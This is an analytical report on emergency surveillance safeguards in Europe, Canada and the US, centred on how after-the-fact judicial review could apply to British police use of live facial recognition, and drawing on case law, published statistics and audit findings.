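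Bulgaria's experience shows that changing the law does not guarantee careful judges. The European Court first condemned the country's surveillance system in 2007. Even then, Bulgaria's emergency route was better than Russia's, because a judge had 24 hours to confirm surveillance that had started urgently and could decide what happened to the material collected. Bulgaria then rewrote parts of its law and set up a special supervisory bureau.

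In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Court recognised these improvements but again found a violation, partly because judges had often issued surveillance warrants without real explanations, using wording that could fit almost any case. The Court took this as a sign that they had not examined the requests properly. An emergency procedure that depends on the same judges has the same weakness, even if its deadline is short.

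In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), five Polish nationals complained to the European Court of Human Rights about secret surveillance that police and other agencies call operational control, the storage of everyone's communications data for possible later use, and the lack of any remedy for people who suspected surveillance. The Court found three violations of the right to private life. One concerned a 2016 counter-terrorism law that let the head of the internal security agency monitor foreigners for up to three months without a court's approval.

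In an emergency, Polish police can also start operational control with a prosecutor's consent while they apply to a court. If the court does not agree within five days, they must stop and destroy the material. The deadline applies to the court's decision as well as the request, so the surveillance ends if the court is slow. These rules are strict on paper, but Polish courts approve nearly all requests for operational control. According to the ECBA, a European association of criminal defence lawyers that intervened in the case, the Court found that judicial review did not make up for the system's other defects.

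Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has pointed out since the judgment that police must justify a surveillance request but the court order approving it contains no reasons. UODO considers this incompatible with European standards and has again called for a change in the law. Without reasons, nobody can tell from the order whether the judge found a real emergency or even considered the question.

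### Germany: write it down and keep a judge on call

In February 2001, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on when officials may search a home without a judge's order. The German constitution requires a judge to order home searches unless there is "danger in delay" (*Gefahr im Verzug*), meaning that waiting for a judge would put the purpose of the search at risk. Police had come to rely heavily on this exception. The Court held that its use must remain exceptional, and that police and prosecutors must justify it with facts about the particular case. A general belief that suspects tend to destroy evidence is not enough, and officials may not create the urgency themselves by waiting too long.

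The Court then made these limits enforceable. Officials must record, before the search or immediately afterwards, the facts that made it urgent and whether they tried to reach a judge. Courts can review the claim of urgency in full, without deferring to the officer's judgement. They must also arrange for a judge to be available, because otherwise every evening search would count as urgent simply because no judge was on duty.

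This ruling meets the Canadian objection that detailed notes are impractical in an emergency by letting officials write them straight afterwards. The reviewing judge also learns whether anybody picked up the phone, which a file usually doesn't show.

The duty to keep judges available took much longer to settle. In 2019, 18 years after the first ruling, the Constitutional Court had to specify that a judge must be reachable from six in the morning until nine at night every day of the year. Courts need a night service only if night searches are more than exceptional. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice had already held that evidence is inadmissible if police deliberately bypass the judge.

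Under a separate emergency rule for wiretaps in the German Code of Criminal Procedure, a prosecutor can order interception when there is danger in delay, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days. The Code also requires the authorities to notify the people affected once notice would no longer endanger the investigation. The authorities need a court's approval to delay notice more than twelve months after the surveillance ends. People who are notified have two weeks to ask a court to review whether the surveillance was lawful.

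Two studies from 2003 examined how well judges reviewed wiretap requests in ordinary cases. In *Rechtswirklichkeit und Effizienz der Überwachung der Telekommunikation*, Hans-Jörg Albrecht, Claudia Dorsch and Christiane Krüpe of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg analysed criminal case files from 1998. Judges had refused about 0.4 percent of wiretap requests, and only about a quarter of their orders gave substantial reasons. In *Wer kontrolliert die Telefonüberwachung?* ("Who controls telephone surveillance?"), Otto Backes and Christoph Gusy found that judges mostly adopted the orders prosecutors had drafted.

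A judge who agrees with a prepared draft can sign it, but one who disagrees has to write an explanation, which makes approval much easier than refusal. The Dutch review committee has a similar burden when it refuses a request under the Temporary Act. Both German studies used files from before the 2001 ruling, so they cannot show whether it improved anything. They show that the judges who were supposed to confirm a prosecutor's emergency order worked in a system where refusals hardly ever happened.

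### Where the courts agree and differ

| Question | Supreme Court of Canada | European Court of Human Rights | German Constitutional Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| May officials start without a judge? | Yes, to prevent serious harm | Yes, if the law defines urgency narrowly | Yes, if the facts of the case show urgency |
| Must they record their reasons at the time? | No | No general rule | Yes, before or immediately after |
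| Must anyone review a use that has already ended? | Only if somebody challenges it | Yes, including its urgency and the material collected | A court must be able to review it fully |
| Must they tell the person? | Yes, or provide an equivalent safeguard | Yes, once it is safe, unless anyone can complain without proof | Yes, in principle, once it is safe |

The German column combines the 2001 ruling on home searches with the Constitutional Court's later case law on secret surveillance, which treats notification as part of the right to go to court. None of the three courts has set a maximum number of hours for all emergencies. They disagree mainly about who should check emergency surveillance that ended before a judge saw it. The Canadian judges left this mostly to the person under surveillance, while the European Court expects an independent reviewer to do it without waiting for a complaint.

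The Canadian solution of notifying people afterwards suits a kidnapping, where police tap a few known phones. It would work badly for live facial recognition, because police could not notify thousands of passers-by without identifying them first. A court applying the reasoning of *Tse* to such a system would probably have to look for the "satisfactory substitute" that the judgment allows, and an independent review of every use is the obvious candidate.

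Governments have found it easier to comply with rulings that call for new rules than with rulings that call for judges to decide more carefully. Canada's Parliament passed a notice requirement within a year, although the notices often do not arrive. Bulgaria also changed its law, but 15 years after the first judgment its judges were still approving surveillance without proper reasons. Careless decisions are harder to see than a missing clause in a law, so a legislature can satisfy a court on paper long before anything changes for the people under surveillance.

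## Live facial recognition in Britain: what a late refusal could undo

British police deploy live facial recognition without asking a judge or any other outside body for approval, before or afterwards. The EU's 24-hour rule does not apply to them, and the checks on them come from courts, regulators and published statistics, sometimes years later. But the police publish enough figures to estimate how much would already have happened if a judge refused to approve a deployment a day after it took place.

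The Home Office reported in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025. The figures cover only overt use, in which police put up signs near the cameras. Secret use falls under separate surveillance law.

### From camera to arrest

The software turns each face in the video into a set of numbers and compares these with the numbers for every face on the watchlist, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) explains. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score reaches a set match threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two faces and decides whether to speak to the person. If no score reaches the threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data and blurs the face on the operator's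 screen.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) sets the threshold at 0.6 or higher, and usually at 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the system misses more of the people police are looking for.

William Webster, who oversees police use of these tools in England and Wales as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has warned that policing could be reduced to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", according to the technology news site The Stack. The Met's record suggests that officers reject some alerts. In the year to September 2025 its system produced ten false alerts, and officers did not stop four of the people it had misidentified.

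National police guidance requires a superintendent to authorise each deployment in writing. In an urgent case, a force may let an inspector, who is more junior, start one. A superintendent must then be told as soon as practicable and either authorise it to continue or order it to stop. The guidance sets no deadline in hours. The process works like an emergency route, except that the reviewer belongs to the same police force.

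The Met's policy allows deployments at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be, for major events and other protective security operations, and where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will probably be at a particular place. The last of these is closest to what the EU AI Act permits. Police choose most hotspots well in advance, so they would rarely need an emergency route for them.

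### Millions of faces, a dozen false alerts

| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, calendar year 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

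The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The 2025 face and arrest figures are from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and the 2025 false alerts are from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The Croydon results are from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The rail figures are from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The three Met rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

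The second column counts faces rather than people, so a commuter who walks past twice can be counted twice. The system deletes the data of anyone it does not match, so it has no record linking the two scans.

The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, which is ten false alerts among three million faces. The share of alerts that are wrong would matter more to a person who has been flagged. Each of the 962 arrests presumably followed a correct alert, and some correct alerts did not lead to an arrest, so at most about one alert in a hundred was false. Sussex Police reported 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

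In Croydon, a south London borough with high crime rates, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts instead of using its usual vans. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that the pilot led to an arrest every 35 minutes of deployment. Of the 173 arrests, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, and others concerned rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with a year earlier, but that comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. The Met planned to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

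The rail trial cost £320,000 and led to no arrests, though its false alert rate was about the same as Croydon's. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that a deployment was worth it, because a system can be right about nearly everyone who passes and still scan half a million faces without leading to an arrest.

### Courts, auditors and statistics

The first major challenge came from Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The force had no clear criteria for whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. It had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased. Forces then rewrote their policies, but the ruling came more than two and a half years after the first scan.

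The second challenge failed. On 23 February 2024, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers near London Bridge stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy left officers too much choice about where to use the cameras and against whom.

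In April 2026 the High Court found the Met's September 2024 policy clear enough to satisfy human rights law. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy's limits on purposes, places and watchlists supplied what the court in Bridges had found missing. The case concerned only this policy, which the Met adopted after Thompson's stop, so the judges did not review the rules that applied at the time of the stop.

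The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached public bodies' legal duty to consider equality. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions open. The court also refused to admit expert reports on how effective the technology was and how much of London it could cover, because they did not help it decide whether the policy was lawful. A judge deciding whether to approve a particular deployment under the AI Act's test would have to consider effectiveness, because a search that is unlikely to find anyone is hard to call necessary.

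Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had audited five police forces by September 2026 and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. An audit can change how a force works, but the ICO does not review each deployment to decide whether it was justified.

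Essex Police had paused its live use of facial recognition before the auditors arrived, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). By then it had carried out 77 deployments, the last on 26 August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The pause shows that a force can correct itself, but nobody outside the force had approved any of those deployments.

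Published statistics are the fastest of these checks, and British forces publish more about live facial recognition than American agencies do about emergency wiretaps. But the forces compile the figures themselves, and the figures leave out missed matches because a force usually cannot tell when a wanted person has walked past without triggering an alert.

### The November 2026 plan

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, conceded in its consultation that to understand why police may scan faces on the high street, a Croydon resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own policies. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the rules give neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

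On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on live facial recognition. Police would have to show that their use of it is proportionate and based on intelligence, scanning an area only when they believe wanted people could be there. They could use only technology that independent testers had checked for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor forces, and a statutory code would set the detailed rules. In extreme cases of non-compliance, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

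An injunction would be a much stronger sanction than an auditor's recommendation. But it would restrict a force's future use of live facial recognition after serious failures, and would not let a judge rule on whether Friday's deployment in Croydon was justified.

The consultation asked whether police should sometimes need permission from an independent body, but the November announcement does not mention such a requirement. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the plan will go into the Police Reform Bill, so Parliament could still add one.

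Among those who responded, the human rights organisation Liberty made the clearest case for independent authorisation. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* advocates a model inspired by the EU AI Act, in which legislation would set out a short list of permitted purposes and the most intrusive uses would need outside approval. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch asks the government to halt the rollout until auditors have examined police forces thoroughly, because it does not trust forces to apply safeguards themselves.

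Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He wants the watchdog to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance, and asked who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He did not ask for outside approval of each deployment. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports police use with safeguards and wants data protection law to stay central.

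After the High Court ruling, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, urged ministers and Parliament to enable live facial recognition rather than "over-regulate" it. But Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, endorsed legal safeguards and independent oversight.

The police reasonably argue that scanning a face in the open, with signs up and the data deleted immediately, intrudes less than tapping a phone and should not need the same approval. The High Court also rejected the claim that the technology had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. But a phone tap usually targets a few people whom police already suspect, while live facial recognition scans everyone who passes the camera. Requiring approval before a hotspot deployment would add paperwork but would seldom let a suspect escape, because police plan these deployments days ahead. The delay would be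 a serious problem only when police learn at short notice where somebody will be.

### A judge refuses on Saturday

Suppose Britain had adopted the EU's 24-hour rule. At noon on a Friday, police learn that a kidnapping suspect is somewhere near Croydon town centre. They switch on the lamppost cameras and load the suspect's photograph, along with their usual watchlist for the area. The cameras run for eight hours on Friday and four on Saturday morning. The police request authorisation just before noon on Saturday, and the judge refuses it that afternoon. The judge accepts that the search for the suspect was urgent, but finds that no emergency justified looking for everyone else on the list.

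Police in the Croydon pilot made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, which works out to about 101 hours of camera time. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces in those hours, or roughly 4,650 an hour. These rates suggest that by then, twelve hours of scanning would have covered about 56,000 faces and led to about 21 arrests. The chance of at least one false alert would be about one in nine at Croydon's false alert rate, and one in six at the Met's rate for 2025.

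| By the time of the refusal | Estimate | What deletion would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned without a match | about 56,000 | Nothing more, because the system has already deleted the biometric data |
| People wrongly flagged | probably none, possibly one | Removes the alert but does not undo a stop |
| People arrested | about 21 | Removes the alert but does not undo the arrest |
| Usual watchlist | unchanged | Probably nothing, because police hold it lawfully for other purposes |

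A deletion order, the AI Act's main remedy, would therefore achieve very little. The system has already deleted the data of nearly everyone it scanned, and for the others, the alert matters less than the other consequences. The order would still matter if police had kept footage or a record of everybody who passed, and it would prevent them from building such a record later.

The numbers are reliable only if an emergency deployment resembles the pilot. The cameras would scan fewer faces at night, when the streets are emptier. If police had loaded only the kidnapper's photograph, they would have scanned just as many faces but made at most one arrest.

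The 21 arrests also give only a minimum for the number of people stopped. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 were correctly identified but had apparently done nothing they could be arrested for. If a judge had later refused authorisation, all 79 would already have been through a police check that the judge considered unjustified.

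Carlo argues that people may stay away from protests if they expect cameras to identify them. This effect leaves no data, and a judge's refusal the day after a march would come too late for anyone who stayed away.

### What police would keep after deletion

The alerts are easy to delete, but the derived material is more varied, and a reviewer would have reason to treat some parts of it differently from others.

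Most of the 21 people arrested were presumably already wanted. At the 2025 Carnival, the Met's cameras picked out Tabsart Abderahmen, whom the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. Any officer who recognised him could have arrested him. If a judge ordered his release because the deployment was unlawful, officers could immediately arrest him again. Undoing this kind of arrest would achieve little, although the person may have a claim about how police found him.

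Evidence found after a stop is a harder problem. If the proportions matched Croydon's, about four of the 21 arrests would be for breaches of court-imposed conditions, which police may discover only after a stop. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham alerted officers to Oghenekaro Adeda, a registered sex offender under a court order not to use software that hid his browsing history. The officers found a private browsing application, and he went to prison for 20 months.

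If a judge had refused that deployment the next day under the AI Act's rule, police would have deleted the image, the template and the alert. They would have kept what officers found on Adeda and their account of finding it. American foreign intelligence law would go further and keep such evidence out of any official proceeding. An English criminal court may exclude evidence that would make the proceedings unfair, but it does not have to exclude evidence just because the surveillance was unlawful. Adeda's lawyers would have had to argue for exclusion after the alert that led officers to him had been deleted.

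Police photograph people in custody and use those photographs for facial recognition searches of recorded images. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. Someone arrested on Friday because of an unlawful scan could therefore be easier for police to find afterwards than before, even if the live system had deleted every trace of the match. So could a companion arrested at the scene. Deleting these photographs would need a separate rule, because police take them under their ordinary powers of arrest.

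Nobody can delete what officers have learned. They know that the man was in Croydon on Friday, whom he was with and perhaps where he is living now. They can write this in a notebook or pass it to another investigation, whose officers may not know that it came from a refused search.

Deletion also removes the alert, the watchlist photograph and the similarity score, which a wrongly flagged person like Thompson might need to prove what went wrong.

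### What a judge would need to see

A judge reviewing a wiretap can usually understand the grounds for it from a description of the suspect and the crime. To review a live facial recognition search, the judge also needs four kinds of information about the system.

The judge should know who is on the watchlist, why each category of person is included, and where and when police got the photographs. In the Croydon example, a judge who saw the list would have known that the emergency concerned only one person on it. Liberty's response refers to children on police watchlists, which a judge would want to know about. The judge should also know how long the list is, because a longer list gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

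The judge needs to know the threshold police used, whether anybody changed it during the deployment, and the error rates at that threshold. The Met's 0.64 and the 55 used in a test of the Essex system belong to different software, and a judge cannot tell from either number alone how many false alerts to expect. Police in a hurry also have an understandable reason to lower the threshold, since missing a kidnapper seems worse than stopping a few strangers.

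Facial recognition can miss people who are on the watchlist or wrongly flag people who are not, and the rate of either error can differ by group. In the Essex test, the system recognised 94 percent of Black men on the watchlist but 86 percent of white men, so if a hundred wanted men from each group walked past, it would flag eight more of the Black men. A system can be fair on one measure and unfair on the other.

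The Met cites independent testing by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the force's system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Yet eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the ethnic make-up of the crowd that passed the cameras. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If a third were, it would do so about one time in 300, and chance would be a poor explanation. A judge would need to know the make-up of the crowd as well as the errors, and police who delete unmatched faces at once can only estimate it.

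The log should show when the comparisons started and stopped, which watchlist and threshold were in use, every alert, and how the officer responded to each one. With these records, a judge could check whether the cameras kept running after police had caught the kidnapper, or whether somebody added names on Friday evening. The Met can report that officers spoke to six wrongly flagged people for under five minutes each only because somebody recorded those encounters.

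The judge would also need a realistic estimate of what the search could achieve. In the rail trial, police scanned half a million faces without making an arrest, while in Croydon the same kind of technology led to an arrest every 35 minutes. If a request describes only the danger the suspect poses, and gives no reason to think he will pass these cameras, the judge cannot tell which result to expect.

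## Which design features make later review count

A full file helps the judge only if the law makes the judge's decision matter. Emergency routes differ on almost every point that affects this:

| Emergency route | Deadline | Reviewing body | Urgency reviewed? | After a refusal | Person told? | Emergency figures public? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, live facial recognition | Request in 24 hours | Judge or independent authority | Not expressly | Stop; delete data, results and outputs | No duty | Not separately | None on record yet |
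| Australia, surveillance devices | Request in 48 hours | Judge or tribunal member | Yes | Judge may end it and restrict use of the data | No general duty | Yes | No public record of what the reviewer decided |
| US, foreign intelligence wiretaps | Approval in 7 days, or it stops | Secret court | Not a required finding | No use in court; limits on other use | Sometimes, if a US person | No, only to Congress | Wrong or missing facts in ordinary applications |
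| US, phone-logging devices and cell-site simulators | Order in 48 hours, or it stops | Court | No | Stop | No duty | No | Agencies did not get the orders |
| Britain, interception and hacking | Decision in 3 working days | Judicial Commissioner | Not clearly | Stop; commissioner may order destruction | No duty | Yes, but not refusals | Cameras left running; systems unable to delete |
| Netherlands, intelligence services | Request "without delay" | Three-person committee | Yes, separately | Destroy everything | Not normally | Yes | Slow written requests |
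| Canada, wiretaps to prevent serious harm | None fixed | None, unless someone challenges it | Only at trial | No automatic consequence | Yes, usually within 90 days | Yes | Half of British Columbia's recent notices came back |

### Defining the emergency

A narrow definition of an emergency lists the dangers that justify starting at once and requires that officers could not have reached a judge in time. The clearest evidence for a narrow definition is the audit of American cell-site simulators. As Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023) also describes, the department's policy treated more cases as urgent than the statute did, and the auditors blamed the mismatch for some of the missing court orders. The audit shows that a loose definition causes mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that a strict one prevents abuse. Canadian police use their strictly worded power mostly for kidnappings and threats, but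 nobody knows how they would have used a looser one.

Officers can also create an emergency by waiting. Germany's Constitutional Court does not accept urgency that officials caused themselves. But in *Kentucky v. King* (2011), which Bar-Gill and Friedman discuss, all but one of the US Supreme Court justices let police rely on an emergency they had caused by knocking and announcing themselves when they could have got a warrant. The German rule is easier to enforce if the law also sets a fixed period, as the Dutch seven-day test does, because the reviewer then only has to compare two dates.

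For facial recognition, the definition of an emergency should cover the watchlist too. According to Liberty, the Met's watchlist for every deployment in 2025 contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people and barely varied across London. A force that loads such a list to find one kidnapper is using that emergency to search for about 15,000 other people. The law could limit an emergency watchlist to the people whose conduct or disappearance caused the emergency.

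With a narrow definition, the police lose some opportunities. If British law required a danger to life, an agency could not use an urgent warrant for an arms dealer on a two-day visit, and would have to get both approvals within a day. That is tolerable if a commissioner is available, but much less so if none can be reached until Monday.

### Ruling on urgency separately

The reviewer can rule separately on whether the surveillance was justified and whether it had to start before approval. The Dutch committee does this. From 2023 to 2025 it found that the emergency route was wrongly used in 25 of about 526 emergency requests, or roughly one in twenty. A reviewer who gave only one ruling would probably have recorded many of these as ordinary approvals.

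The Dutch figures are good evidence that a separate ruling exposes misuse. Its effect on behaviour is uncertain, because the committee attached no consequence to its four adverse rulings in 2025, and nobody has explained why emergency requests fell that year.

The ruling itself takes little extra work. The reviewer needs to know when officers learned of the threat, when they started surveillance and whether they tried to reach a judge, and the file should record all of this anyway. Choosing a consequence is harder, because destroying intelligence that the service could have collected lawfully a week later harms the public as well as the service. A milder option would be to require a more senior official to approve the next few times the same unit starts surveillance in an emergency.

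### A deadline that stops the surveillance

Under an automatic stop, surveillance ends unless the reviewing body has approved it by a fixed time. The AI Act's deadline applies only to requesting approval, so surveillance does not end automatically if the decision is late.

Without a fixed deadline, the Dutch AIVD took more than ten days to write up most of its emergency requests in the first half of 2024. The TIB reports that, since it and the other supervisor complained, the services have submitted most of these requests as quickly as possible. Pressure from supervisors can therefore partly substitute for a deadline, at least while it continues.

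An approval deadline has no effect on surveillance that ends before it. Simulator searches may last only an afternoon, and in Russia a wiretap that ended after 47 hours escaped effective review. The duty to request approval must therefore continue after the surveillance stops.

Software could enforce the stop, for example by shutting down a facial recognition system after 24 hours unless police entered a code issued by the reviewing body. The FBI has a weaker version, in which staff must enter the approving official's name and the date before they search foreign intelligence data for an American. The Justice Department's inspector general counted 49 searches without the required approval in the first year of the rule, 26 of them after the first two months. Some may have happened before the FBI finished changing its software, but staff can also enter a name without having asked for approval,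 and a code from an outside body would be harder to invent.

If surveillance must stop unless a reviewer approves it in time, justified surveillance may end because the reviewer is ill or overloaded. During the pandemic, Britain gave its commissioners longer to decide, which protected the operations but left the people under surveillance less protected. A rota of stand-in reviewers would protect both.

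### Deleting what the search led to

The model is American foreign intelligence law, whose limits cover material derived from surveillance even if officials never request approval. An agency can obey such a rule only if it knows which of its records came from the surveillance. In a facial recognition system, police would have to mark every stop, search and custody photograph that followed an alert. A refusal could then require police to remove the photograph from searchable databases, and a court could exclude from evidence anything officers found in the search.

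The case for this feature rests mainly on logic, because no agency publishes figures on how completely it removes derived material. The available evidence is discouraging. Some British systems could not delete intercepted data, and the FBI kept the records for about three-quarters of the phone numbers in its exigent and blanket letters. The Dutch interior minister, however, maintains that the AIVD has always managed to destroy data after a refusal.

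Deleting derived material can let a guilty person go free or destroy information that would save a life. The American exception for threats of death or serious injury would be sensible elsewhere too. Deletion can also destroy evidence of police misconduct. The reviewing body could prevent this by keeping a sealed copy of the alerts and the log after police have deleted theirs.

### Penalties for not applying

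The threat of prison for US federal agents who knowingly fail to apply for a phone-logging order has not ensured that agencies apply.

Losing access to the tool is a more credible threat, because an agency can impose it without a trial. Since June 2023, FBI staff who repeatedly make improper searches through negligence can lose access to foreign intelligence data or have to change jobs. The FBI extended the penalties in July 2024 to staff who approve improper searches.

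It is hard to tell whether these penalties work. An audit after the FBI's 2021 and 2022 reforms found that 96 percent of searches complied with the rules, a 14 percent improvement on the first audit, according to an FBI announcement carried by HSToday, a homeland security news site. The FBI published that result in May 2023, before the penalties existed. Later audits also found few violations, but by then the FBI had made other changes too.

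Penalties can also discourage proper use. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told DOJ OIG they worried that staff were not running searches they should run and might miss a threat. For emergency surveillance, the penalty should therefore fall on officers who do not ask a judge for approval. If officers were also penalised when a judge refused a good-faith request, they would have a reason to hide doubtful cases.

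### Telling people and publishing figures

Notifying people that they were under surveillance lets them challenge it. Courts have relied heavily on notification, but the evidence of how it works in practice is poor, since half the letters counted in British Columbia's recent reports never arrived. Live facial recognition allows a cheaper way to notify the people it affects most. Officers could give everyone they stop after an alert a slip with the deployment's reference number, which the person could use later to look up the reviewer's decision without giving the police an address.

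This would require a place to publish the decisions. Liberty proposes a central public register of all police use of facial recognition, with 14 days' notice of deployments except in urgent cases. Adding the result of each late review to the register would have little downside when the cameras are overt. For secret deployments, a judge would need the power to delay publication.

Separate statistics on emergency use would show whether police were relying on the exception too often. Britain already publishes such figures, so doing so is practical. IPCO reports urgent use even for powers that do not need a judge's prior approval, such as following someone covertly in public, for which 499 of 5,814 authorisations in 2024 were urgent. These figures can expose a problem early enough to fix it. IPCO noticed, for example, that police were overusing the Priority 2 grade for phone data. But the correction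 came from IPCO's complaints to the police, so the example supports counting urgent requests more than publishing the count.

A useful table would give the number of emergency starts and how many were submitted, refused because the case was not urgent, refused on other grounds, or withdrawn. No country in the comparison publishes all of these figures. Compiling them would take a clerk a few days a year, and secrecy is a weak reason to withhold national totals.

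### An expert and an advocate

One of the Dutch committee's three members is a technical expert. Britain's commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel before they decide, and in 2024 panel members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and the Metropolitan Police, among others. The panel also helped IPCO work out how to oversee agencies' use of AI.

The evidence that experts improve decisions is anecdotal. The TIB noticed that a hacking request left out technical risks, but it knew of those risks from other work. It still misunderstood the scope of a military interception plan. Experts matter more for facial recognition, where a judge without one may not know what a similarity threshold of 0.64 means.

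Experts cost money and can be hard to find outside working hours, but they could do much of their work in advance. An expert could examine the software, its error rates and the sources of the photographs once a year, so that an emergency request would only have to cover what had changed.

An advocate for the absent person would argue against the police in front of the reviewer. James Robertson, a former judge on the foreign intelligence court, thought the court needed one. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) gives a further reason, drawing on the work of Stephen Smith, an American magistrate judge. Smith explains that hardly anyone appeals against secret orders for customer data. The customer does not know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and the government prefers not to risk a bad precedent. Magistrates therefore decide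 with "literally no appellate guidance". If an advocate had a right of appeal, rulings from higher courts would give magistrates some guidance.

No country in the comparison routinely appoints an advocate for the target in emergency requests, so there is no record of how well this works. The usual objection, delay, is weaker once emergency surveillance has begun, because the police already have what they urgently needed. If the surveillance has ended, taking a day to hear the advocate would do the police little harm. If it is still running, the delay harms the target, so the advocate should be able to ask for a pause.

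### Matching the log against the register

None of these features helps if officers never submit a request. To find those cases, somebody has to compare a record of what the system did with the requests officers submitted.

Suppose a city's police can run live facial recognition on 200 street cameras. Whenever the software starts comparing faces, it logs the time, the cameras, the threshold and a code identifying the watchlist. It adds another entry when anyone changes the watchlist or the threshold, and another when the comparison stops. Each entry goes immediately to a server run by the data protection authority, where police cannot edit or delete it. The reviewing body keeps its own register of requests.

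At the start of April, the authority compares the two lists for March. The log contains 31 activations and the register contains 28 requests, 27 of which match an activation. Of the four activations without a request, two were tests with an empty watchlist. The other two were real searches on a Saturday night that nobody submitted for authorisation, so they are not counted in the month's approval rate, which might still be 100 percent.

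The one request without an activation also needs an explanation. Police may have called off the search, or they may have used a system that is not connected to the log. A monthly comparison is frequent enough to find such patterns, and the server could send a warning whenever an activation reached 24 hours without a request.

The closest working example is the audit of FBI searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data. Each week, Justice Department lawyers start checking the previous week's recorded searches. DOJ OIG reports that in the year to April 2025 they reviewed about 9,089 searches and found 127 violations, including the 49 without approval. Most of the rest were small mistakes, including 37 typing errors. This is strong evidence that checking every entry catches missing approvals.

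The audit also shows how searches can escape such a check. The lawyers had a full list only of the searches that FBI staff had labelled as concerning Americans. When they examined 10,667 searches with the opposite label, they found 64 that staff had mislabelled, 57 of them without approval. One person working from outdated guidance accounted for more than half of all the mislabelled searches that these reviews found. The filter tool, which the FBI did not count as a search, was a bigger gap. An AI system should therefore log every face comparison, whatever officers or developers call it.

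A phone-tapping scandal in Greece shows why the log must be out of reach of the people who run the system. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs how intruders tapped about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, from around August 2004 until March 2005. The network's equipment could normally hold one list of the taps staff had requested and another of the taps actually running. A tap that appeared only on the second list was probably illegal. Vodafone had no list of requested taps because it had received the tapping software in an upgrade but had not bought the part that manages requests.

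Even with both lists, Vodafone might have missed these taps. The intruders' software kept the tapped numbers in its own hidden memory and apparently altered the commands that would have revealed it. Vodafone found the software only after text messages went undelivered. The company then removed it at once, which probably warned the intruders, and a later upgrade wiped access logs that investigators could have used. For facial recognition, an auditor should therefore compare the log with something the software does not control, such as officers' arrest reports.

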